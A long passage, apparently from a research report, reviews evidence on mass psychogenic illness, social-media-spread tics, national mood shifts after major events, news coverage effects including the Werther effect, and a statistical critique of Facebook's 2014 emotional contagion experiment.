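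Most outbreaks occur in groups whose members know one another and spend their days together. The psychiatrist François Sirois reviewed 70 outbreaks and found that 34 were in schools and that most of the patients were girls or young women. Some researchers attribute the difference between the sexes to women's lower status, which gives them fewer ways to protest or escape. Reporting may exaggerate the role of schools, since officials are especially likely to investigate when children fall ill. Close ties aren't necessary, though. *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools* mentions outbreaks among strangers in airports and stations, and these may spread through different processes.

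People usually fall ill after seeing or hearing someone who is ill, or hearing about them. *Recurrent Mass Hysteria in a Secondary School in Nepal* (Nepal, Marhatta and colleagues, 2025) describes an outbreak that began with a 16-year-old girl. Doctors attributed her abnormal behavior to psychotic depression. A few days later, several of her classmates developed similar symptoms. The illness then spread during a school assembly, where everyone could see it, and the school closed. Researchers disagree about who tends to fall ill first. Some describe people who are unusually vulnerable to stress, and others describe popular or dominant members of the group, whom more people watch.

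The surrounding culture must also accept the symptoms as illness. Hempelmann's explanation is that illness lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. A pupil can leave school if she is sick, for example, but only if others recognize her behavior as sickness. He argues that fainting and dizziness serve this purpose in Western countries today, while laughing or dancing would only attract odd looks. The first pupil affected in an outbreak of falling at a London school later said that she had enjoyed the attention and used her symptoms to escape problems at home and at school. Hempelmann calls this explanation the most speculative part of his argument and does not think it applies to everyone in an outbreak.

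### Two forms, and how they end

In 1987, the psychiatrist Simon Wessely divided outbreaks into two types. The anxiety form produces fainting, nausea, headaches, chest tightness and rapid breathing. The motor form affects movement and can involve seizures, running, dancing or, as at Kashasha, laughing. According to *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022), the anxiety form follows a sudden fright and usually passes within 24 hours, while the motor form develops over weeks or months and fades gradually.

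Outbreaks can mix the two. At a secondary school in Botswana in March 2019, students had headaches but also moved their legs abnormally and struggled to walk. A hospital admitted 133 of them within days, according to *Predictors of mass psychogenic illness in a junior secondary school* (Siamisang, Phologolo and colleagues, 2022).

Outbreaks tend to grow quickly and then decline as they run out of susceptible people. In the infection-style model, the decline begins when each patient passes the illness to fewer than one other person on average. Closing a school can hasten the end by separating patients from those who might copy them. It also removes patients from the place that was causing the stress, so it is hard to say which effect helped.

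However, closing a school can spread the outbreak. When the Kashasha school closed, its pupils spread the illness to their home villages, and when it reopened, 57 girls had attacks. The medical team in Nepal relied mainly on explaining the illness to students, parents and guardians. This is sensible if fear is driving the outbreak, but a single case without a comparison can't show whether it worked.

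### The risk of missing a physical cause

Doctors have often diagnosed mass psychogenic illness after failing to find another cause, but tests only rule out what they test for. Rankin and Philip found no sign of food poisoning or toxic substances in the patients they tested. Hempelmann accepts that clinical evidence can never completely exclude a virus, and no blood samples are known to survive. But he considers a virus unlikely because the illness did not spread like an infection and no known virus causes those symptoms.

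Investigators can find stress in almost any school, so a psychological explanation can seem obvious even when it is wrong. The risk of this error is greatest when poisoning is plausible. In November 2019, 113 students from two schools in Addis Ababa arrived at a hospital on the same day. They were receiving meals from a school-feeding program, so doctors had good reason to suspect the food. In *Mass Hysteria among Beneficiary Students of the School-Feeding Program in Addis Ababa*, Jebessa, Deksiso and colleagues (2022) based their diagnosis of mass hysteria on toxicology tests of the food, laboratory results and psychiatric evaluations.

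Physical and psychogenic illness can also occur together, because the first person to fall ill sometimes has an ordinary disease that others then unconsciously imitate. Doctors therefore increasingly look for positive signs of a *functional* disorder, one in which the nervous system works abnormally without visible damage. For example, a patient's symptoms may stop when something else holds their attention. According to *Functional tic-like behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic*, doctors treated functional diagnoses as a last resort for too long. Positive signs make an individual's diagnosis more reliable, but to find out what made the whole group ill, investigators still need to know who fell ill, where and in what order.

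### Two broadcasts

An outbreak that needs face-to-face contact can only grow as large as the group that meets. Broadcasting could in principle remove this limit. The most famous supposed example is Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on October 30, 1938. The play used fake news bulletins to describe a Martian invasion, and newspapers reported the next day that listeners across the United States had panicked.

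Historians now think the panic was greatly exaggerated. A ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2% said they were listening to the program. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that at least a million people had been frightened or disturbed, but he conducted his surveys weeks afterward, when people had read about the panic. He also counted people who were only disturbed or excited. Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, since radio was taking their advertising. Some listeners were terrified, but there is no good evidence of a nationwide panic.

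On December 16, 1997, an episode of the Pokémon cartoon broadcast in Japan showed several seconds of red and blue light alternating about 12 times a second. Ambulances took 685 viewers, most of them children, to hospitals. Flashing at this rate can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so for some of the children the cause was the light itself rather than contagion.

The number of children with reported symptoms later rose to about 12,000. Most of them had headaches, dizziness or nausea, which are more typical of anxiety than of epilepsy. In a 2001 paper, Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued that many of these children had a psychogenic illness, brought on by alarming news reports and by talk at school the next day. The timing supports their argument, though not conclusively, because some news programs replayed the flashing scene and children with mild symptoms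 may have mentioned them only when asked. The case probably combined a small physical outbreak with a larger psychogenic one, but nobody can say exactly how many children belonged to each.

### Le Roy

Between August 2011 and January 2012, students at a high school in Le Roy, New York, suddenly developed tics (quick, involuntary movements or sounds). Martindale and Mink put the total at 18 female patients and one male. Other counts differ because they cover different dates and people. The state health department's report covered the first 12 students. Three of them had pre-existing conditions, including one already diagnosed with Tourette syndrome, a long-term tic disorder, according to a local news story (Owens, *Three of the original 12 students with tic-like symptoms in Le Roy*). Eight others were diagnosed with conversion disorder, an older name for functional neurological disorder. By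 February 2012, Good Morning America (2012) was reporting nearly two dozen cases, including a 36-year-old.

Many parents rejected the diagnosis and suspected a chemical spill more than 40 years earlier. Newsday's *Upstate girls suffer unique condition* reported that local officials had tested the air and ruled out mold and chemicals. Old contamination would also be an odd explanation for an illness that began in one school year and mostly affected girls.

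Some of the patients posted videos of their symptoms on YouTube and Facebook, and television programs covered the story intensively. Martindale and Mink say the patients, who did not all belong to the same social group at first, formed a new one around their illness. Experts suspected the publicity was making the symptoms worse. This is plausible, but nearly all the patients attended one school and could have seen one another's tics there, so it is unclear from Le Roy whether video alone can spread tics.

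### Tics and online videos

An outbreak that began in Germany is a stronger candidate for spread through video. In February 2019, Jan Zimmermann launched a YouTube channel about living with Tourette syndrome, which gained a million subscribers in less than three months. From May 2019, a specialist clinic in Hannover began seeing patients who had watched such videos and developed similar symptoms. It had diagnosed 44 of them by September 2021. *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) reports on the 32 who agreed to take part in a study.

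The patients' behavior differed from typical Tourette syndrome, in which simple tics begin gradually in early childhood. Their symptoms usually started abruptly, at an average age of 19, and consisted mainly of complicated actions and phrases. Patients threw food, hit themselves and shouted insults, as Zimmermann did in his videos. Seven patients also shouted the German word for French fries, another of his phrases. This is much less likely to be a coincidence than the shared insults, many of which were common German swear words.

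Fremer and colleagues called this "mass social media-induced illness" and described Zimmermann as its "virtual" first case. Their patients were already vulnerable. All but two had other psychiatric symptoms, nearly half had been bullied, and 15 also had Tourette syndrome.

Similar cases soon appeared in other countries, mostly among teenage girls. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics in children* (Jack, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) measured the increase in England using the medical records of 3.9 million people aged 4 to 18. The table shows how many had a tic recorded for the first time, per 10,000 people per year.

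| Group | 2015–2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–18 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| Boys aged 12–18 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Girls aged 4–11 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Boys aged 4–11 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 15.1 |

The rate among teenage girls peaked in March 2021, at the equivalent of 24.7 per 10,000 per year, then began to fall. Jack and colleagues counted tics of every kind and did not know what each patient had watched. Their data show that far more girls went to doctors with tics, but not what caused the increase.

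Researchers have proposed three main explanations: the videos, the stress and isolation of the pandemic, and greater awareness among doctors. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, since at least 19 of the 32 German patients fell ill before COVID-19 reached Germany. Greater awareness can't fully explain the cases either. At a Boston hospital, new cases of functional tics rose from 2 to 17, while cases of ordinary tics fell only from 114 to 112. If doctors had just relabeled ordinary tics as functional, the ordinary cases should have fallen by about as much as the functional ones rose.

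The evidence linking videos to tics is mixed. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) covered 39 studies and found a strong association between social media use and the onset of these tics. But the share of patients known to have seen tic content online varied greatly.

| Patients | Number | Had seen tic content online |
|---|---|---|
| Calgary, Canada | 20 | 100% |
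| Copenhagen, Denmark | 28 | 96% |
| International registry | 294 | 57% |
| Birmingham, England | 105 | 50% |
| Catania, Italy | 11 | 36% |
| Sydney, Australia | 22 | 18% |

The registry includes patients from several of the same clinics, so the rows are not fully independent. Clinics may also have asked different questions. The table omits the Hannover patients because the clinic selected people who had seen such videos, so their figure would necessarily be 100%.

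Even a high figure would prove little without data on how many healthy teenagers had seen the same videos. Videos tagged #tourette had 4.9 billion views on TikTok by the time of Martindale and Mink's review. A later study in Calgary found no significant difference in exposure between patients with functional tics, people with Tourette syndrome and people with neither. Some patients may also have sought out the videos because they already had tics. Of 16 patients at a North Carolina clinic for whom the timing was known, 10 had seen the videos before their tics began, 2 only afterward, and 4 not at all.

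A small outbreak in Minnesota suggests that tics can still spread in person. Eight girls at one high school developed tics in the fall of 2021. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024) reports that all eight had seen tics in person, while only three had seen them on social media. The investigators concluded that direct contact was the more likely cause. This was the only group of cases in the review that did not come from a specialist clinic. Such clinics see people whom other doctors have chosen to refer, and heavy publicity about "TikTok tics" could affect that choice.

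Cavanna and colleagues also point out a risk of circular reasoning. If doctors expect functional tics to be complicated, they will classify more patients with complicated tics as functional, and their studies will then confirm the expectation. A European diagnostic guideline counts resemblance to a popular influencer as one feature supporting the diagnosis, which could inflate the apparent link to videos in the same way.

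Videos very probably influenced what form the illness took, which is a separate question from whether a person became ill at all. They explain the shared phrases, and may explain why half the Hannover patients were male, like Zimmermann, when 87% of patients in the international registry were female. One theory is that repeated viewing leads the brain to expect a particular movement so strongly that the body produces it involuntarily. *Case Report: Autism-like phenomenology in functional neurological disorder* describes this theory as still debated.

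The evidence that videos increased the total number of people who became ill is weaker. Functional movement disorders in general rose early in the pandemic. One American group reported 60% more new patients in the pandemic's first eight months, and only 4 of the 45 new patients had tics. Many people whose tics improved went on to develop other functional symptoms, such as seizures. Some of the teenagers who copied tics might therefore have become ill in another way without the videos, and no study has been able to count how many would have stayed well.

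Most patients eventually improve. In *Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness* (2025), Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues interviewed 30 of the Hannover clinic's patients about 26 months after their first assessment; another 23 did not take part. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved, four had not changed and none had got worse. Patients did better if they were diagnosed early and if being ill no longer brought them benefits such as extra attention or fewer chores. Those who had cut their time on social media did not improve significantly more than others, but the group was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A Canadian study that followed 83 patients also found improvement on average, but between 19% and 25% got worse over each six-month period.

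*Pathways to Care for Young People Diagnosed With Functional Tic Like Behaviours* says that new cases appear to have become less common since the pandemic, though doctors still see them.

### Severe effects on few people

Outbreaks can change individuals far more than any average effect on mood described so far, but they have done so only in small groups or in a small share of a large group. Suppose everyone who fell ill at Kashasha felt worse by 2 SD, a large but arbitrary figure. Since 60% of the girls fell ill, the school's average would have fallen by 1.2 SD. In Nshamba, where 2.2% of people fell ill, the average would have fallen by 0.04 SD under the same assumption.

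These outbreaks hardly change the average emotional state of a whole country. The rise in tics among English teenage girls from 2015–2019 to 2021 was about one extra case a year for every 940 girls. If each affected girl felt worse by 2 SD for the entire year, the average for all teenage girls would fall by 0.002 SD. A German household survey suggests that milder cases could be more common. Between 0.17% and 0.36% of respondents described tics that fit the social media pattern, which would mean more than 100,000 people nationally. But none of them had a formal diagnosis, and Gary and colleagues rate the study's quality as low. Even if 0.36% of people felt worse by 2 SD all year, the national average would fall by less than 0.01 SD.

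Nobody designed any of these outbreaks. Zimmermann was making popular videos, and the Pokémon animators wanted an exciting scene. Researchers identified the vulnerable people only after they had fallen ill, so probably nobody could have produced the same result on purpose. But a system that reaches hundreds of millions of people doesn't have to identify them, because some of its users will be vulnerable to whatever it shows. The same may be true of the delusions some people have developed while using chatbots.

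Harm of this kind is easy to miss in a randomized experiment. If a feed caused tics at the rate seen in England, a year-long trial with 1,000 teenage girls in each group would produce about one extra case, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

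## News coverage and events that move a whole country's mood

A terrorist attack, an epidemic or an election can change the mood of much of a country within days. These swings are useful benchmarks for the effects of software because they show how far and how long a population's mood shifts when something important happens.

### September 11

Schuster and colleagues interviewed 560 American adults three to five days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to *Terrorism and Mental Health*, 44% reported at least one substantial symptom of stress, such as insomnia, nightmares or irritability, and 90% reported at least one symptom to some degree. Rates were highest near New York, but people across the country also reported substantial stress. The survey has no matching figures from before the attacks, so it can't show exactly how much of this stress was new.

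Most of the distress caused by the September 11 attacks faded within months. In a national survey, Silver and colleagues (2002) found that 17% of Americans outside New York City had symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the attacks two months afterwards, and 5.8% had them after six months. Everyday mood may have recovered sooner. Cohn, Mehl and Pennebaker (2004) counted words in the online diaries of 1,084 Americans. The writing became more negative straight after the attacks and returned to its usual tone in about two weeks, though this may be partly because the diarists had gone back to writing about other things.

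### The start of the pandemic

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how anxious they felt yesterday. The average rose from about 3.0 at the end of 2019 to 5.2 in late March 2020, as the country locked down, and had fallen to around 4 by May. Individual answers have a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, so the rise at its peak was about 0.7 standard deviations. Some of the rise may be due to a change in how the office ran the survey.

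Symptoms of poor mental health rose much less. Robinson and colleagues (2022) pooled 65 studies that questioned the same people before and during the pandemic. On average, symptoms were about 0.10 SD worse in March and April 2020 than before the pandemic. From May to July the difference was 0.07 SD and no longer statistically significant. A feed that worsened such symptoms by 0.1 SD would match the average effect of the pandemic's first weeks.

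Most countries have no frequent surveys of this kind. *Global evidence of expressed sentiment alterations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) instead used 654 million posts from Twitter and Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. The researchers excluded posts about COVID-19 itself and classified the rest as positive or negative with a language model, which, unlike a word count, takes context into account. Sentiment fell in every country they studied, by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

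That SD measures how much a country's average sentiment varied from day to day before the pandemic, which is usually far less than mood varies between people. Suppose individuals' moods have an SD of 20 points on a 100-point scale, while the national average has a day-to-day SD of 1 point. A drop of 0.85 SD in the average would then be 0.85 points, or about 0.04 of the SD between people. The 0.85 figure is best compared with other changes in expressed sentiment, and Wang and colleagues give several.

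| Comparison | Drop in expressed sentiment (SD) |
|---|---|
| Monday instead of Sunday | 0.18 |
| A day above 40°C instead of one at 21–24°C | 0.21 |
| A hurricane nearby | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| The start of COVID-19 | 0.85 |

The drop in sentiment ranged from less than 0.15 SD in Greece and Tunisia to 3.3 SD in Australia. Countries took between 1.2 days (Israel) and 29 days (Turkey) to complete half of their recovery. Lockdowns did little further harm on average. Sentiment rose slightly in the first week compared with similar countries that locked down late or not at all.

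In 46% of countries, sentiment recovered to more than 1 SD above its pre-pandemic level. It seems unlikely that nearly half of these countries were much happier in May 2020 than in January, so the season or changes in what people posted probably account for some of the recovery.

Measured mood also depends on which posts are counted. *Social Media Insights Into US Mental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that sentiment in American tweets about the virus rose in early 2020, while sentiment across users' tweets on all subjects fell. The only statistically detected change in the all-subjects series came around basketball player Kobe Bryant's death in January.

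The Hedonometer, a word-count index from the University of Vermont, averages happiness ratings, from 1 to 9, for the words used in English-language tweets. Its daily score usually stays close to 6. Its lowest scores in 2020 came during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, rather than in March, when the pandemic took hold. As with any word count, this may reflect what people were discussing more than how they felt.

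### Elections

An election can change many people's moods without moving the national average much, because the winners' reaction partly offsets the losers'. *Losing Hurts* (Pierce, Rogers and Snyder, 2016) found that the 2012 US presidential election made supporters of the losing party considerably less happy but barely affected supporters of the winner. The losers' drop in happiness was about twice as large as the effect of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing on Boston residents.

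Such disappointment often passes quickly. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) questioned a small group of Texas voters before the state's 1994 election for governor and again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected to be less happy a month after a loss, but they were about as happy as before the vote.

A survey that reported only the average would miss much of this, as well as most of the effect of a feed that cheered half its users and upset the other half.

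### Coverage of the Boston Marathon bombing

Most people learn of a distant attack only through the media, so researchers have no group that experienced the event without coverage. They can instead compare people who followed the coverage for different lengths of time.

*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 American adults, taken two to four weeks after the attack. Participants reported how often they had experienced each of 30 symptoms of acute stress, and how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombing in the week after it. The researchers adjusted for earlier diagnoses of depression and anxiety, exposure to previous disasters, and characteristics such as income and education.

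People who reported following coverage of the bombing for six or more hours a day scored about 16 points higher for stress than those who reported less than an hour and a half. Direct exposure to the bombing added only about 6 points. The heavy followers also had about nine times the odds of high acute stress, which affected 4.5% of the whole sample.

The comparison is less surprising given that "direct exposure" included having someone close at the scene. About 9.6% of participants met this definition, but only 1.2% had been at or near the bombing themselves. *It matters what you see*, a later article by members of the same team, describes heavy media exposure as a stronger predictor of stress than "being present at the site". But the original analysis doesn't analyze the people who were there separately, and with only about 53 of them, any estimate would have been imprecise.

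The hours are also imprecise, because the researchers added together participants' separate figures for television, radio, print, online news and social media. Someone who scrolled through social media for three hours with the television on would count as having six hours of exposure, and the highest total in the data was 33 hours a day.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the news coverage caused the distress or the distress led people to the coverage. Frightened people may follow the news more closely and may also remember spending longer on it. Holman and colleagues accounted for how much television people had watched before the bombing, which hardly changed the result. But a person with no diagnosis and ordinary viewing habits could still have turned to the news because they were unusually frightened by the attack. The researchers think influence in both directions is the most plausible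 explanation. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms*, a survey conducted after the 2015 attacks in Paris, has the same weakness, since it measured distress and remembered media use at the same time.

The emotional tone of news coverage may matter as well as how long people watch it, so hours alone may be a poor measure of exposure. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* examined the period around the bombing's first anniversary, when coverage was generally positive, and found that the link between coverage and changes in distress depended on the coverage's emotional tone.

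### Distress and the next attack

If distress and news use reinforce each other, one attack could leave people more vulnerable to coverage of the next. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* by following 4,165 people from the Boston sample for three years. They surveyed the participants again after six months and two years, then once more starting five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016.

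People who had followed the Boston coverage for longer had more post-traumatic stress six months later. Those with more stress worried more about future events at the two-year survey. People who worried more then spent more time on coverage of the Orlando shooting and reported more acute stress.

The surveys were taken in sequence, which makes them better evidence than a single questionnaire because later worry can't have caused earlier news use. But as with friends' similar moods, a hidden trait could produce the same pattern. People who are anxious by temperament may follow every attack closely and feel distressed each time, even without an earlier diagnosis. Habit may also explain much of the news use, since hours spent on the Orlando coverage correlated more strongly with hours spent on the Boston coverage three years before (0.39) than with earlier worry (0.23).

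The last step of the cycle is the least certain, because the final survey measured news use and stress at the same time. Thompson and colleagues also added some links to their statistical model after seeing that these would improve its fit, so the exact pathway needs testing on new data. Such a cycle is plausible, but the study doesn't show how much less distress people would feel if they watched less news.

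### Negative news gets more clicks

News outlets don't report a representative sample of what happens. *Manufacturing Pessimism* summarizes research showing that editors give prominence to negative, large and unexpected events, and that broadcasters often lead with violent crime because it holds viewers' attention. Online, editors can measure attention precisely.

Upworthy, a website famous for its emotional headlines, showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines shown a total of 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. The headlines in each test led to the same story, so its subject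 can't explain the difference.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that a fault in how the website stored pages had probably prevented proper random assignment in about 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

The effect is reliable but small. Readers clicked on the average headline 1.39% of the times it was shown, so one more negative word meant about three extra clicks per 10,000 showings. Other differences in wording mattered far more. In one test, four headlines for the same story had click rates between 0.41% and 0.65%. An editor who always picked the headline with the most clicks would choose negative headlines somewhat more often than chance, but many of the headlines chosen would be neutral or cheerful.

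Words associated with sadness attracted clicks, those associated with fear reduced them, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that all three would attract readers. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public and clicking is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negative articles do spread more through sharing, which would add to any negative tilt in the articles that feeds later rank.

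These experiments show that outlets seeking clicks have a reason to write more negative headlines, but none of them measured how the headlines made readers feel.

### Reporting on suicide

A report of a celebrity's suicide causes most readers passing sadness at most, but it may contribute to the deaths of a few people who are already at risk. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe that people blamed for a series of suicides.

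*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies of suicides in the general population after media reports of celebrities' suicides. Suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) over periods that were typically about four weeks. The rise was larger after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other public figures (8%), perhaps because more people identify with entertainers.

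In a country of 100 million people with 12,000 suicides a year, about 920 would normally occur in four weeks. A 13% rise would add about 120, or one additional death for every 830,000 people. Like the outbreaks of tics, this would not show up in a national average, but it would be among the gravest effects news coverage can have.

The studies compare the periods before and after a report, so something else could have changed at the same time. They also can't fully separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself, which may distress admirers however carefully journalists report it. They follow up for at most two months, so they don't show whether the total over a longer period rises by as much.

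The 13% estimate may also be too high. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that studies with weak or null results were missing from the published literature. Three of the 14 studies concerned one actor, Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the estimate to 10%. An earlier review by Stack found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of the findings it collected, although many small studies would miss a rise of this size even if it were real. Domaradzki's *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021) reviewed 108 papers and reported that most of them support a causal link. A causal effect is the most likely explanation for the rise after celebrity deaths, but before-and-after comparisons can't prove it.

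Ordinary reporting on suicide has not been shown to increase suicides. Across five studies, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which was indistinguishable from zero. This average may hide opposite effects, because the studies counted harmful and helpful stories together.

Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis may have a protective effect, called the Papageno effect after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, found less research on the protective effects of media coverage than on its harmful effects. Stronger evidence came in 2022, when a team led by Niederkrotenthaler pooled randomized trials of stories about hope and recovery. Among participants who were already somewhat vulnerable, the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by about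 0.2 standard deviations. The trials measured thoughts soon after reading, so they don't establish that such stories prevent deaths.

The World Health Organization and many national bodies advise journalists not to glorify a suicide or report it repeatedly, and to say where readers can find help. Some journalists object that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they work. But following the advice takes little effort and the harm it might prevent is irreversible, so it is worth following even if the 13% estimate isn't exact.

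## The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

A social media company can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave others alone, whereas researchers usually can't decide who follows the news coverage of an attack. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of users and counted the emotional words in those users' own posts.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the study. They concluded that emotions can pass between people through text alone.

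In *Research at Facebook* (2014), Mike Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, writes that studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' positive posts made people feel bad. He says Facebook ran the experiment to find out whether this was true and whether the company should change anything. Kramer and colleagues also describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

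### How the experiment worked

Facebook's ranking algorithm already left out many posts, because people's friends wrote more than anyone could read. For the experiment, Facebook also withheld posts based on their emotional words. No researcher read the posts. A program marked a post as positive if it contained at least one word from LIWC's positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. By this standard, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

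Facebook ran two tests in parallel, withholding positive posts in one and negative posts in the other. Each time a user opened the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the user's account number. A withheld post could still appear at another viewing, and users could always find it on the friend's page. The tests did not affect private messages.

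Withholding positive posts makes a feed less positive, but it also leaves fewer posts to read, and people may write differently simply because they have seen less from their friends. Each test therefore had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The tests needed separate control groups because a 10% chance of missing each positive post would remove 4.68% of all posts from a person's feed, while the same chance of missing each negative post would remove only 2.24%.

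The experiment included 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update during the week of the experiment, and they wrote more than 3 million posts containing 122 million words. The groups had used emotional words at similar rates the week before. The main outcome was the percentage of each person's words that were positive or negative. Kramer and colleagues compared each treated group with its own control group, giving more weight to people with higher withholding probabilities.

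### Changes in what people wrote

In each group, people's own words shifted slightly toward the emotion that remained in their feeds. The table gives the published results, and its last column shows *d* recalculated from the *t* statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error.

| Posts withheld | Words counted | Change in percentage points | *t* | *d* as published | *d* from *t* |
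|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. Participants who posted wrote an average of about 200 words that week, and at that rate a person would have used one fewer positive word every five weeks. Positive words made up about 5% of the average person's writing and negative words about 1.7%, so the two largest changes were relative drops of roughly 2% in positive words and 4% in negative words. Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* compares an effect of 0.02 SD to raising the average height of American men by a twentieth of an inch.

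People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. The 3.3% drop is proportionally larger than the change in positive words. It also matters more to a company that measures engagement, because it suggests that removing positive posts makes people write less.

The 0.3% drop may be due to chance. Kramer and colleagues tested the 0.3% and 3.3% drops with Poisson regression, which assumes that counts vary only as much as independent random events would. But some people write far more than others. If the standard deviation in how much people wrote was as large as the average, two groups of 155,000 would often differ by 0.3% without any treatment. A 3.3% difference would be very unlikely, provided the groups had written equal amounts before the experiment. Kramer and colleagues report comparing the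 groups' earlier use of emotional words, but not how much they had written.

### Two errors in the published figures

The most widely quoted figure from the experiment, *d* = 0.001, is almost certainly ten times too small. For two groups of equal size, *d* is about 2*t*/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of people. With *t* = 2.71 and *n* of about 310,000, this gives 5.42/557, or 0.0097. The same formula reproduces the other three published values of *d*.

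The formula is approximate because Kramer and colleagues used weighted regressions. But if the withholding probabilities were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the weights would raise the result only to about 0.011.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Because *d* is the change divided by the SD, a change of 0.04 percentage points in negative words with a *d* of 0.001 requires an SD of 40 percentage points. Negative words averaged 1.7%, and percentages with that average cannot have an SD above 13. The results of the test that withheld negative posts imply an SD of about 3.5 for the same measure.

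The other error is in the result for positive words, which increased when Facebook withheld negative posts. The paper gives the probability of a difference this large arising by chance as below 0.003, but *t* = 2.19 implies about 0.03. This looks like a misplaced zero. The corrected probability makes this result the weakest of the four, and it is only modest evidence in a sample this large.

The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), corrected Guillory's affiliation in July 2014 but left these figures unchanged. An effect of 0.01 SD is still very small, so the correct value matters mainly for the paper's claims about scale.

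### The claim about scale

Kramer and colleagues argue that even an effect of 0.001 SD is "not negligible" at Facebook's scale. They write that in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates every day. If they based this estimate on the wrong value of *d*, the true number would be in the millions.

However, that number is probably a small share of the total. Participants alone wrote about 5.8 million emotional words that week, or more than 800,000 a day. Facebook had about a billion users by early 2013. If they wrote only a quarter as many per person as the participants did, they would still have produced over 300 million a day, and a few hundred thousand would be about one in a thousand of them.

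The 0.1% is an average change in word use, and Kramer and colleagues did not report how the effect varied between people. Some commentators misread the figure as a share of people. An article in The Conversation, for example, calculated that 0.1% of Facebook's users was more than a million people.

The effect's statistical significance does not make it important, because very large samples can make tiny differences significant (Pew Research Center, 2014). With 310,000 people, any effect above about 0.007 SD would pass the usual test.

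A small effect on something important can still matter across a large population. Kramer and colleagues mention public health, because emotions are connected to physical health. But that connection involves what people feel, and the experiment measured only what they wrote.

### Words and feelings

Yarkoni, a psychologist who defended the experiment, doubted that it had changed many people's feelings. He imagined logging on to post about an "awesome day" at the beach and seeing that an acquaintance's father had just died. He might tactfully decide not to post, without feeling any sadder. If one participant in five left out a single positive word that week for reasons like this, the average would fall by about as much as it did.

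Word counts also misread short posts. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, an article in The Atlantic, discusses the psychologist John Grohol's example of "I am not happy", which counts as positive because it contains the word "happy". In a long text, other words may outweigh such a mistake, but Facebook classified a whole post by a single word. Smithsonian Magazine's *Not Only Was Facebook's Massive Mood Manipulation Study Not Very Nice* pointed out that the tool also misses sarcasm and emojis. These errors affected the treatment as well as the outcome, since Facebook would have withheld "I am not happy" as a positive post.

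Random errors of this kind cannot explain the results, because they would affect the treated and control groups equally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the altered feeds changed what people wrote, but it doesn't follow that they changed how people felt.

Kramer and colleagues justified the LIWC word count by saying that it correlates with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, examined the studies they cited and found little support for this use of it. One of those studies, led by Guillory, had found that LIWC could not distinguish groups expressing negative emotion from neutral groups.

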